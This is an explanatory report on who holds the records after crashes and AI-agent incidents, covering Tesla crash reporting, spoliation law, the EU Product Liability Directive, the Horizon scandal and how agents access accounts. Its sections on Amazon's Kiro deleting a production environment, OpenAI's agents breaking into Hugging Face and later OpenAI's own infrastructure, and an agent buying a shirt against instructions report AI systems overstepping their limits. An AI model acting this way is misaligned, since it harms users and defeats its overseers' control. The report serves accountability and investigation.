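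The driver told police he had passed out while using Autopilot, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*. ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026) reports that Avila's family sued the driver and Tesla. Four days after the crash, Tesla executive Ashok Elluswamy gave the company's version on X. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes him as writing that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100%, reached 73 mph and kept the pedal down after the crash.

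At that point the family had only the accounts of the two parties they were suing. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, published its preliminary findings on 15 July. Its report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), confirms that the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more advanced assistance system. But data recovered from the car indicated that he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator to 100%, and that the car was going over 70 mph when it crashed.

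The driver was right that the system was on, but the data contradict any suggestion that the software chose the speed. Tesla's account was accurate on the main point. The same numbers would have been much less convincing if only Tesla had been able to read them.

### How the safety board gets its data

The NTSB can inspect a wreck, test its parts and subpoena records without the carmaker's consent. But it often needs the carmaker's engineers, and it lets companies join an investigation as "parties" to provide technical help. Tesla and the Harris County Sheriff's Office are parties to the Katy investigation. The board's rules exclude anyone who represents claimants or insurers, so Tesla can help with the investigation but lawyers for the family suing it can't.

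The preliminary report says only that the data came from the vehicle, not which computer stored them or who decoded them. If Tesla and the board both relied on the same file, decoded with Tesla's software, the board's matching finding confirms that Elluswamy reported the file accurately but is weaker evidence that the file was correct. A reading from the car's crash recorder would be a better check, because investigators can buy a tool to read its pedal data.

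The board also had security-camera footage, which showed the car continue straight through the junction and hit the house. Footage like this can't show where the driver's foot was, but it can provide a separate check on speed. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second, or roughly a metre between frames of a video with 30 frames a second. An investigator who measures the distance between two driveways can count the frames the car takes to pass from one to the other and calculate its speed without any data from the car.

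A pedal sensor can't distinguish a deliberate press from the weight of an unconscious driver's foot, so the reading doesn't disprove the driver's claim that he passed out. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which may suggest a motive for overriding the system but doesn't show that he was conscious. The preliminary report also doesn't cover whether the system was still steering or whether it warned him. The NTSB hasn't yet determined the probable cause, so The Next Web overstates the board's findings when it says the NTSB blamed the driver.

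The family's case against Tesla may depend on some of those missing details, such as whether the car should have limited its speed as it approached a house. Federal law bars the family from using the board's eventual conclusion on probable cause as evidence in a suit for damages, but it can use the board's factual findings.

An earlier Texas crash is a clearer example of a record refuting a false claim. In April 2021 a Tesla Model S crashed and burned near Spring, killing both people in it, and local police officials said nobody had been in the driver's seat. The NTSB (2021) tested a similar car at the site and found that Autopilot's cruise control would switch on there. Its steering function would not, according to a Verge article reproduced on thevergetoday.pages.dev (2021). The NTSB's laboratory then repaired the burnt crash recorder with help from its manufacturer. The data indicated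 that the driver's seat was occupied, with the belt fastened, and that the driver had pressed the accelerator as far as 98.8%.

### What carmakers must report

The NTSB investigates few road crashes. NHTSA covers many more by requiring companies to report them under an order it first issued in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to named companies and runs until April 2028.

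A company must report a crash on a public road within five days of learning of it if its driver-assistance or automated driving system was engaged and any of these things happened:

- someone died or went to hospital for treatment
- a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a car
- an air bag fired

For automated systems that do all the driving, the five-day rule also covers crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, and companies must report many minor crashes monthly. A news story or lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period, even if the company hasn't verified the facts. Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

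*NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, says the 2025 amendment significantly eased some of the order's duties. The deadline for reporting the most serious crashes, for example, went from one day to five. Five days still seems quick enough for a regulator to secure evidence, provided the company preserves the data in the meantime.

The company fills in the report, including whether the system was engaged. NHTSA says some companies reported supervised systems as automated ones, or the reverse, under earlier versions of the order. A company must send an update if it learns something materially different about whether the system was engaged.

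The report also depends on the company finding out about the crash. According to a 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office, a severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends data to Tesla, and this has reportedly happened in several fatal crashes. The company could still learn of the crash from a news story, but it might have no data to verify whether the driving system was engaged.

### Why the window is 30 seconds

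Under the order, a system counts as engaged if it was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. A failed attempt to switch it on during that time also counts. NHTSA described the same window in a notice in May 2026.

A shorter window would leave out some crashes in which the system had been driving until just before the impact. UN Regulation 171 uses five seconds, as do Tesla's own published safety statistics. The choice of window affects how the same event appears in the data:

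| When the system switched off | Status at impact | Five-second window | 30-second window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.65 seconds before impact (Benavides v. Tesla) | off | engaged | engaged |
| 4 seconds before impact (Saint Amour, according to Musk) | off | engaged | engaged |
| 20 seconds before impact (invented) | off | not engaged | engaged |

In June 2022 NHTSA published an analysis of 16 crashes in which Teslas had hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot had aborted control less than one second before impact, which suggests that the last-moment abort in Benavides was not unusual. The finding doesn't establish that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off so that the company could blame the driver, as some people concluded. A system may abort because it has finally detected a problem it can't handle, and switching off a second before impact wouldn't keep a crash out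 of either window.

NHTSA's later findings focused less on the last second. When the agency closed that investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Tesla's systems did too little to keep drivers engaged, according to *Tesla’s Autopilot and Full Self-Driving linked to hundreds of crashes*, another Verge article, on thevergetoday.pages.dev. It also found that Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which an air bag or similar device deployed. By the agency's estimate, air bags deploy in only 18% of police-recorded crashes, so Tesla's data covered a minority of crashes.

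The long window also takes in crashes that the software may not have caused. At 60 mph, a car travels half a mile in 30 seconds. A driver could switch the system off, drive that half-mile, then hit a tree while looking at a phone, and the crash would count as "engaged". The Katy crash counts too, although the driver was pressing the accelerator. The reports are useful for finding crashes to investigate, but their total is not a count of crashes that the software caused.

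### Fatal crashes with the explanation withheld

NHTSA publishes the reports, but companies may ask it to keep three fields confidential:

- the version of the automated system
- whether the car was within the conditions for which the company designed the system
- the narrative, a written description of the crash

Tesla asks for all three on nearly every report about its supervised systems. According to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Tesla has redacted 99.9% of its narratives, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none. Tesla files about 85% of the industry's reports on such systems, though Electrek acknowledges that this may be because Tesla's customers drive more miles with them.

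The public version still shows the place, time, vehicle and speed before the crash. Electrek uses these details to match reports with local news stories. Its list, last updated on 15 October 2026, has nine fatal crashes that the press had covered without mentioning driver assistance. Tesla listed the system as "verified engaged" in eight and reported it as engaged in the ninth. These are four of them:

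| Place | What the public had heard | What Tesla's report added |
|---|---|---|
| Clute, Texas | the driver may have had a medical episode | system engaged, 104 mph |
| Lake Mary, Florida | a lorry hit a car that had stopped on a motorway for no known reason | system engaged, 0 mph |
| Moraine, Ohio | a "sedan" killed a motorcyclist | the car was a Tesla Model X, system engaged |
| Pattonsburg, Missouri | the driver "veered off" the motorway | system engaged, 73 mph |

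Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further cases in November.

The visible fields leave some questions unanswered. In the Clute crash, the medical explanation and the engagement status are compatible, although another Electrek article argues that neither can fully explain what happened. Tesla's systems don't normally let a driver set a speed of 104 mph, so a driver who fell ill might have been pressing the accelerator, or the system might have switched off during the last 30 seconds. In Lake Mary, the car may have stopped because the driver didn't respond to warnings, which would suggest that a safety feature worked as designed, although it left the car in a dangerous place. Or the car may have braked for something that wasn't there, which would suggest a fault.

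Tesla probably has the evidence to answer some of these questions. According to Electrek, Tesla told NHTSA that it held the crash recorder data, the data the car had transmitted, video and the police report for the Moraine crash. Electrek has asked the local police whether Tesla gave them raw data or only its interpretation. After the police inspection in Benavides v. Tesla, that question is worth asking about any crash.

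Tesla's legal case for confidentiality is stronger than Electrek suggests. The Washington Post sued for the hidden fields, and a federal judge ruled largely for Tesla and NHTSA. *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that the judge found that releasing the version data and the narratives would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown such harm for the third field, on whether the car was within its intended operating conditions. A competitor could plausibly learn from the version data and narratives, for example by comparing how successive software versions had failed. It is less clear why that would justify hiding entire narratives, including sentences about the weather or which car had right of way.

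Disclosure can also help the company. In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 of its narratives about crashes involving its automated driving system (not its supervised systems). Electrek, which had criticised the secrecy, concluded that the system wasn't at fault in most of the crashes, though it found some concerning.

NHTSA can read the narratives despite the redactions, and it can ask for more information. In December 2025 it asked Tesla about 22 reported incidents, and in its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked to keep marked parts of its answers private. The regulator can check Tesla's account, but a victim's family can't see what it checked or what it found. Tesla can also publish data that support its account, as it did within days in Katy.

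### Amazon's account of its coding agent

Companies that run AI agents face less outside scrutiny than carmakers do. In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service that helps customers track their spending went down for about 13 hours in one region. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

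Amazon publicly rejected the report. It said the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It also said the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or a manual action.

Both accounts may be accurate. The newspaper's sources described which program took the action, and Amazon explained why the program had permission to take it. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in its statement that Kiro issued the deletion. If Kiro did, "user error, not AI" describes who Amazon thinks was responsible but leaves out that Kiro's deletion caused the outage.

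A fairly small record of the deletion command, its source, the permissions in force and any human approval could settle most of this. Amazon wrote an internal report, but TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the company never published it and that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. Those employees may have had grievances or incomplete information, and Amazon has a product to sell. Outsiders can't tell which account is more complete. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems, but that would be a sensible response to either account.

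A separate dispute in March 2026 concerned Amazon's retail website. An internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but someone deleted the reference before a meeting about the outages, according to Fortune (2026), citing CNBC. The deletion may have been a correction. Amazon said publicly that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had given an engineer bad advice based on an outdated internal page, and that none involved AI-written code. If so, a human took the action on the AI's advice. A log of commands would show only the human, so checking Amazon's explanation would also require a record of the tool's answer.

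### What OpenAI gave outside investigators

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they received and on what terms.

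The three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. The company gave them two main sets of records:

- about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had used, which the researchers reconstructed into more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, with the agents' written reasoning

For the first two visits, the researchers had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out that the set was incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some duplicates, which it had selected with a simpler search for agents that had used the message board.

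To test the larger collection, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated from this that agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. An outsider with only one of the two datasets couldn't do this kind of check. The transcripts didn't include times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed those times and tested their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

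The outside researchers could request more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems. They had no access to the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the outside researchers saw no sign of redaction.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed on seven questions with the outside researchers. The agents' later compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure was out of scope, as was the quality of the company's investigation. OpenAI covered those later events in its own 37-page report, which came out on the same day, according to Fortune (2026). The outside researchers hadn't seen that report in advance and didn't verify it.

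OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty snippets. In return, the researchers could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an explanation in the text, and they wrote that it had not. They took no payment, but they analysed the data with OpenAI's models, including one involved in the attack, using about $400,000 of free credits.

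These terms gave outsiders far more evidence than Amazon did, and Wijk and colleagues praise OpenAI for sharing it. They also write that worry about discouraging AI companies from inviting investigators in future affected their judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. The NTSB doesn't have that problem with Tesla because it can investigate without an invitation.

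No equivalent agency can force AI companies to give such access. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that state laws in California, Illinois and New York are unlikely to force OpenAI to answer the remaining questions. The incident probably falls below their reporting thresholds, and a report would need to include little more than a summary. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation.

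## What courts do when the record is missing or withheld

The NTSB can demand a company's data, but a person who wants compensation usually has to sue. In American and English civil cases, the claimant must prove that their version of events is more likely true than not. If the court finds the two versions equally likely, the claimant loses.

Suppose a driver says the system turned the wheel and the carmaker says the driver did. Without a log, the court has only the driver's word, some tyre marks and a damaged car, and may find the two accounts about equally likely. In that case, the carmaker wins. A missing log therefore usually helps the company that held it, even if the company lost it by accident.

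The same gap helps the driver if the state prosecutes them, because the prosecutor must prove the case, and to a higher standard. Payment law also differs, since it puts much of the burden of proof on the bank. But in a typical compensation claim, the side that needs the records doesn't have them. Courts and legislators have several ways to correct for this, and they disagree mainly about how much the claimant must show about why the log is missing.

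### Lost records in American courts

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and data from the other, a process called discovery. If a company has the log and disobeys an order to produce it, the court can treat the disputed facts as proven.

It's harder to know what to do about a log that no longer exists. Spoliation is the loss or destruction of evidence that a party had a duty to keep. The traditional response is an adverse inference, a finding that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to produce it. Since December 2015, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure has set the conditions for electronic records in federal courts. Under the text reproduced in *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, a court has to ask:

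1. Should the party have preserved the data, because it was in a lawsuit or could expect one?
2. Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is it impossible to restore or replace the data through further discovery?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the court can order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? Only then can the court presume that the data were unfavourable, tell the jury to presume it, or decide the whole case against that party.

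If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the rule offers no remedy.

Suppose a car crashes on 1 March, and its maker deletes trip logs after 30 days. On 20 March the owner's lawyer writes to ask the company to keep the log, but nobody acts on the letter, and the company's system deletes the log on 31 March. The company had a duty to keep the file, and setting it aside would have been a reasonable step. If a good copy survives in the car, it replaces the lost one and the owner gets nothing under the rule. If not, the judge could let the jury hear how the log was lost, or stop the company from presenting certain evidence of its own. The judge can tell the jury to assume the log was bad for the company only if the owner shows that the company lost it on purpose.

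If the lawyer had written on 5 April, the company might have had no duty to preserve the record. Already knowing about a serious crash could be enough to make it expect a lawsuit, but an owner would be unwise to rely on that.

Even gross negligence doesn't justify an adverse inference or the other severe sanctions under the rule, as the US District Court for the District of Maryland confirmed in *Fowler v. Tenth Planet, Inc*. Before 2015, federal appeals courts disagreed about this. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), another Judicature article, the First, Second, Sixth and Ninth Circuits had accepted that negligence could be enough in some circumstances.

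In its note, reproduced by e-Discovery Team, the committee that wrote the new rule explained that it made the change because litigants feared severe sanctions and were spending too much money and effort on keeping data. It also reasoned that data lost through negligence could have helped either side, so the loss alone is weak evidence of what the data contained. Allman (2024) writes in *The Ubiquitous Role of the Specific “Intent to Deprive” Requirement* that the new rule was also meant to set a single national standard.

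The older argument for punishing negligence was that, in fairness, whoever lost the evidence should bear the risk that it mattered. That argument seems stronger when only one side held the log, since the driver could have done very little to prevent the loss. Proving intent would also be hard, as it was in Benavides v. Tesla, where the court found negligence and Tesla had to pay only the plaintiffs' expenses.

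The rule covers electronic information only. *Rule 37(e)* notes that it leaves the law on physical evidence unchanged, which could lead to odd results. In some circuits, a company that carelessly scrapped a car's computer might face an adverse inference, while one that carelessly deleted the same data from a server would not. (The company would no doubt argue that the computer mattered only for its data.)

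### The EU's new presumptions

Claimants in many European countries have had much weaker rights to their opponent's documents than Americans have. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, strengthens those rights for people harmed by defective products. It makes manufacturers liable without proof of fault and counts software as a product.

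The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, so Elena, the invented driver in Spain who hit a parked van in November, can't use it. An older car might come under the directive later if its manufacturer substantially changes it through a software update, because the recitals treat such a car as newly supplied on the date of the change.

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to make the company disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can keep trade secrets confidential. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which could be very useful when a log is full of unexplained codes. Companies can make the same kind of request, so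 a driver might have to hand over phone records.

Article 10 leaves the burden of proof on the claimant, but then requires the court to presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal or foreseeable use.

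The first of these doesn't depend on intent, unlike an adverse inference under Rule 37(e), so the claimant doesn't have to find out why the company failed to disclose the log.

The second can also apply to logs. The recitals give the example of a product that can't log its operation although the law requires it to. A car that lacked a compulsory handover log could therefore count as defective. But the claimant also has to prove that the defect caused the damage. The court presumes this only if the damage is typical of the defect, and a crash isn't typical of a missing log.

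A further presumption applies in technically difficult cases. If a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure but shows that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, the court must presume them. The effect may vary a lot between countries. A German judge normally has to be convinced that a fact is true, so requiring the claimant to show only that it is likely meaningfully lowers the standard of proof. An Irish court already decides civil cases on what is more likely than not, so the presumption may add little there unless "likely" means something less.

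Companies can rebut all of these presumptions. In a dispute about who was steering, producing the log would usually be the best way to do so.

### What the directive leaves out

A company that deleted the log on schedule before anyone asked for it could argue that it hadn't failed to disclose anything, because the log was no longer "at its disposal". The directive sets no general period for keeping logs. An injured person normally has three years to sue from the time they know about the damage, the defect and who is responsible, with an overall limit of ten years. Both periods are much longer than the roughly six months of use that UN experts considered for a car's handover log.

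The directive also covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It excludes damage to the defective product itself and to property used only for work. If Elena's accident had involved a new car, she couldn't have claimed for damage to her own car under the directive, and the van's owner couldn't have claimed for a van used only for deliveries.

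That limits its value for users of AI agents, whose losses are often purely financial. The 24,000-franc sponsorship that an agent agreed to for Sebastian Heyneman wouldn't qualify. Jonas, the invented user whose agent sent his address to a buyer, would have no claim unless something worse followed. He could have a claim if an agent wiped his family photos.

EU countries have to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey, put them into four groups:

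| Progress | Countries |
|---|---|
| Law completed | Hungary, Croatia, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps taken | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some countries have acted since. The German parliament passed its new product liability law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), and Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that it covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Sveriges riksdag's *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag* (2026) says Sweden's law is proposed to start on 1 January 2027, about three weeks late. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*,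 notes that the Austrian government still hadn't put a bill before parliament on 4 December.

The delay matters because an injured person generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company. Courts in a country that is late in adopting the directive into national law must interpret their existing law in line with it as far as they can, but they can't create a presumption that their law rules out.

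National versions may also differ. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to get. The directive generally bars countries from setting stricter or looser rules than its own, so courts may have to decide whether the less demanding wording is allowed.

The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 to help people who sue over someone's fault rather than a defective product. It would have let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume a breach of duty if a company disobeyed. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

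Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that the European Parliament split over the withdrawal in October. Socialist and Green members want AI liability rules back, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, was enough. The AI Act regulates AI companies but gives an injured person no claim for compensation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, a Socialist member, discussed with Jahangir (2026) the gaps left by the withdrawal. The old proposal would have filled only part of them. Its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and an agent that sells keyboards probably isn't one, so Jonas couldn't have used them.

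### How much can a court infer from a missing log?

An adverse inference rests on the idea that companies fail to produce damaging logs more often than helpful ones. Odds make it possible to see how strong that inference is:

new odds = old odds × (chance the log is missing if it was damaging ÷ chance it is missing if it was helpful)

Suppose a court initially thinks a log is as likely to damage the company's case as to help it, and that companies fail to produce 30% of damaging logs and 5% of helpful ones. A missing log is then six times as likely to be damaging as helpful, so the chance that it was damaging rises from 50% to about 86%.

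Now suppose that 20% of all logs disappear innocently, whatever they contain, because of full memory, failed uploads or routine deletion. The company makes its choice only about the remaining 80%:

- chance that a damaging log is missing: 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.30) = 0.44
- chance that a helpful log is missing: 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.05) = 0.24

The odds are now 0.44 to 0.24, or about 1.8 to 1. Other rates of innocent loss give these results:

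| Logs lost innocently | Odds that a missing log was damaging | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 5% | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 20% | 1.8 to 1 | 65% |
| 50% | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |

The best argument for a duty to keep logs is that it would let courts infer much more from a missing one. If companies must keep and back up their logs, they will rarely lose one innocently. Without such a duty, a company can truthfully reply that logs disappear all the time.

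The calculation also supports part of the reasoning behind Rule 37(e). If a court knows that a log disappeared by accident, the chance of losing it was the same whether it was damaging or helpful, so its loss doesn't change the odds. But the court often knows only that the log is gone and that the company calls it an accident.

All of these percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have good measurements of the real ones. The calculation also makes several assumptions:

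- The company knows what is in the log before it decides whether to produce it.
- Innocent losses are equally common for damaging and helpful logs. A violent crash could break this assumption by destroying the equipment that stores or sends the data.
- The company has no other strong reason to withhold the log. If it refuses every request to protect trade secrets, a refusal says nothing about one particular log.
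- The court's starting odds are reasonable. If other evidence makes a damaging log unlikely, say 1 to 6, the same factor of 6 only brings the odds back to even.

A damaging log also isn't the same as a winning case, as the dispute over the snapshot in Benavides showed.

### The order to keep ChatGPT conversations

A court can also try to prevent the loss by ordering a company to keep its data. The best-known such order against an AI company came in May 2025, when The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. The publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs to see whether it had reproduced their articles. They also worried that people who had used ChatGPT to get around paywalls would be more likely to delete their conversations. If so, the surviving logs would have been skewed in OpenAI's favor.

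Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for the deletion or a privacy law might require it. OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The order did not affect Enterprise customers or developers who had an agreement that OpenAI would store nothing.

OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its privacy promises to users who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. The objection was serious because people tell ChatGPT about their illnesses, marriages and legal problems. The court rejected one user's request to join the case to protect users' privacy. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

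OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved the following month. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside and keep preserving data from accounts the publishers identified. Wang then ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

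The publishers needed a huge sample because they wanted to know how often ChatGPT had copied their work. In a dispute like Jonas's, an order to preserve one account's history for a few weeks would affect only him, the buyer and perhaps a flatmate. The privacy objection would be far weaker, especially if Jonas requested the order.

### Horizon: when courts trust the record too much

Producing a record doesn't help much if the court assumes it is right and the other side can't check it. That happened to hundreds of people who ran local post offices in Britain.

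These subpostmasters were mostly self-employed, and the Post Office held them responsible for money missing from their branches. They kept their accounts on Horizon, a computer system built by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed more cash than there was in the till, the Post Office often treated the difference as theft or false accounting. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from a faulty system. Mayer Brown (2025) reports 90 convictions in the previous 11 years, and the size of the increase might have been a reason to suspect Horizon.

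Horizon was also a case of mixed control. In 2019 the High Court found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the original version of the system, some inserted transactions could look as if they had come from the branch. The Post Office had denied for years that such remote access was possible. A subpostmaster who denied entering a transaction could have been right, and the accounts on the branch's screen might not have shown it.

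Fujitsu kept better records, including a log of known errors and an audit store meant to contain everything that had happened in a branch, down to individual keystrokes. The Post Office could request the audit data, but subpostmasters had to rely on the Post Office, their accuser, to obtain and disclose it. Seema Misra's lawyers asked for more data before her trial in 2010 and didn't get all of it. The jury convicted her of theft, and she was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with those of 38 others, after finding serious failures of investigation and disclosure. In 2024 Parliament took the unusual step of quashing hundreds more by statute.

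Section 69 of a 1984 Act used to require anyone relying on a computer record in an English criminal case to show that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office complained that prosecutions could fail on this technical requirement, and the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Since the repeal took effect in 2000, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly "unless there is evidence to the contrary", in the words of the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

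It's unclear how many convictions depended on that presumption. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody ever quoted it in a subpostmaster's case. The UK government blames the convictions on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. But the presumption and the lack of disclosure made each other worse, because a defendant had to produce evidence that Horizon was faulty, and most of that evidence was in records that the Post Office and Fujitsu controlled. Section 69 might not have saved the defendants, since a Fujitsu engineer could have testified that the system was working.

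The government asked for evidence on reform in January 2025. It worried that making prosecutors prove that every device works could slow cases, including fraud and sexual offence trials that depend on phones and emails. That worry is reasonable for a text message whose contents nobody disputes, but much weaker for an accounting system that the defendant says is wrong. Courts have also had trouble with their own software. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* mentions the cover-up of a bug in the English court service's IT that caused evidence to be lost or overwritten, or to appear lost.

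In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed a compromise in the House of Lords. Her amendment, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have abolished the presumption but let courts accept computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts would have had to be reasonably satisfied that other computer evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, cited a letter in which the minister described other countries' rules. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory process for authentication. Lord Arbuthnot said that these countries' criminal courts still functioned.

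Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the minister agreed to keep working on the problem. Arbuthnot understood that she preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure, and he asked for the civil rules to change too. The bill became the UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Act 2026*, which therefore left reform to those rules.

In the same debate, also published by Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how people could challenge a computer error without proper access to the system that produced it. Abolishing the presumption wouldn't give them that access. A subpostmaster would still have needed the audit data, the list of known errors and an expert who could read both.

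## An agent on a user's account: which company holds which record

When an AI agent buys something on a user's account, several companies each hold part of the evidence, whereas after a car crash one carmaker usually holds most of the useful data. The agent provider, which operates the agent, has a record of what the user asked for. The platform (the shop, bank or other service where the user has the account) has a record of what reached its servers. If money moves, a payment service has its own record. A user may need all of these records to show that an agent acted against instructions.

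### Two ways into an account

An agent can work inside the user's logged-in session. When someone logs in to a website, the site puts a small file called a cookie in their browser. The browser sends the cookie back with every click, which is how the site recognizes the user. An agent that controls the same browser sends the same cookie, so the site attributes the agent's clicks to the user. The agent can also do nearly everything the user can, except where the site asks for the password again.

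Alternatively, the platform can give the agent a delegated token. This usually relies on OAuth, a standard that lets an application use an account without knowing the password:

1. The agent's application sends the user to the platform's own login page.
2. The platform lists the permissions the application wants, such as viewing products and placing orders, and the user approves them.
3. The platform issues an access token, a string of characters that represents those permissions.
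4. The application attaches the token to each request, and the platform checks that the token is valid and covers that kind of request.

Access tokens often expire within hours, but the application can usually renew them without asking the user. Permission that a user gave in March may therefore still work in November.

Here is how a shop might log the same order in each case (the details are invented):

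| Field | Shared session | Delegated token |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 19:14:08 | 19:14:08 |
| Account | 4471 | 4471 |
| Access through | browser session 9c2e | application "ShopHelper" |
| Permissions | everything on the account | view products, place orders |
| Command | order one shirt, $27 | order one shirt, $27 |
| User's instruction | no field | no field |

With the shared session, these fields contain no sign of an agent. Any clicks the user made in another tab would have the same session number.

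The token is better evidence, but it shows only that the order came through ShopHelper. If the user can also tap "buy" in ShopHelper's app, the shop's log may look the same whether the user or the agent placed the order. The permission to place orders also covers every order, including ones the user has just told the agent not to place. An extension to OAuth lets an application ask for approval of one specific transaction, but both the platform and the application have to support it.

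Some platforms want agents to identify themselves. JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* require AI agents to label all their traffic and to answer truthfully if the bank asks whether they are human or AI. For agents that comply, those labels would supply the "source" column that many logs lack.

Platforms may also object to shared sessions. Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity, logged in to users' Amazon accounts at their request. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, reasoning that Comet had the users' permission but not Amazon's. The case then went to the Ninth Circuit. If the ruling stands, more agents may have to use tokens, which would produce better records. But Frankfurt Kurnit points out that the ruling would also let platforms decide which agents their customers can use.

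### The shirt that the agent shouldn't have bought

Aashis Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, gives a simple example in Fortune. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent finds one and orders it anyway. The user disputes the charge, and everyone looks up their records:

| Who | What they hold | Which question it answers |
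|---|---|---|
| Agent provider | the instruction, the agent's steps, any request for confirmation | What did the user ask for, and what did the agent do? |
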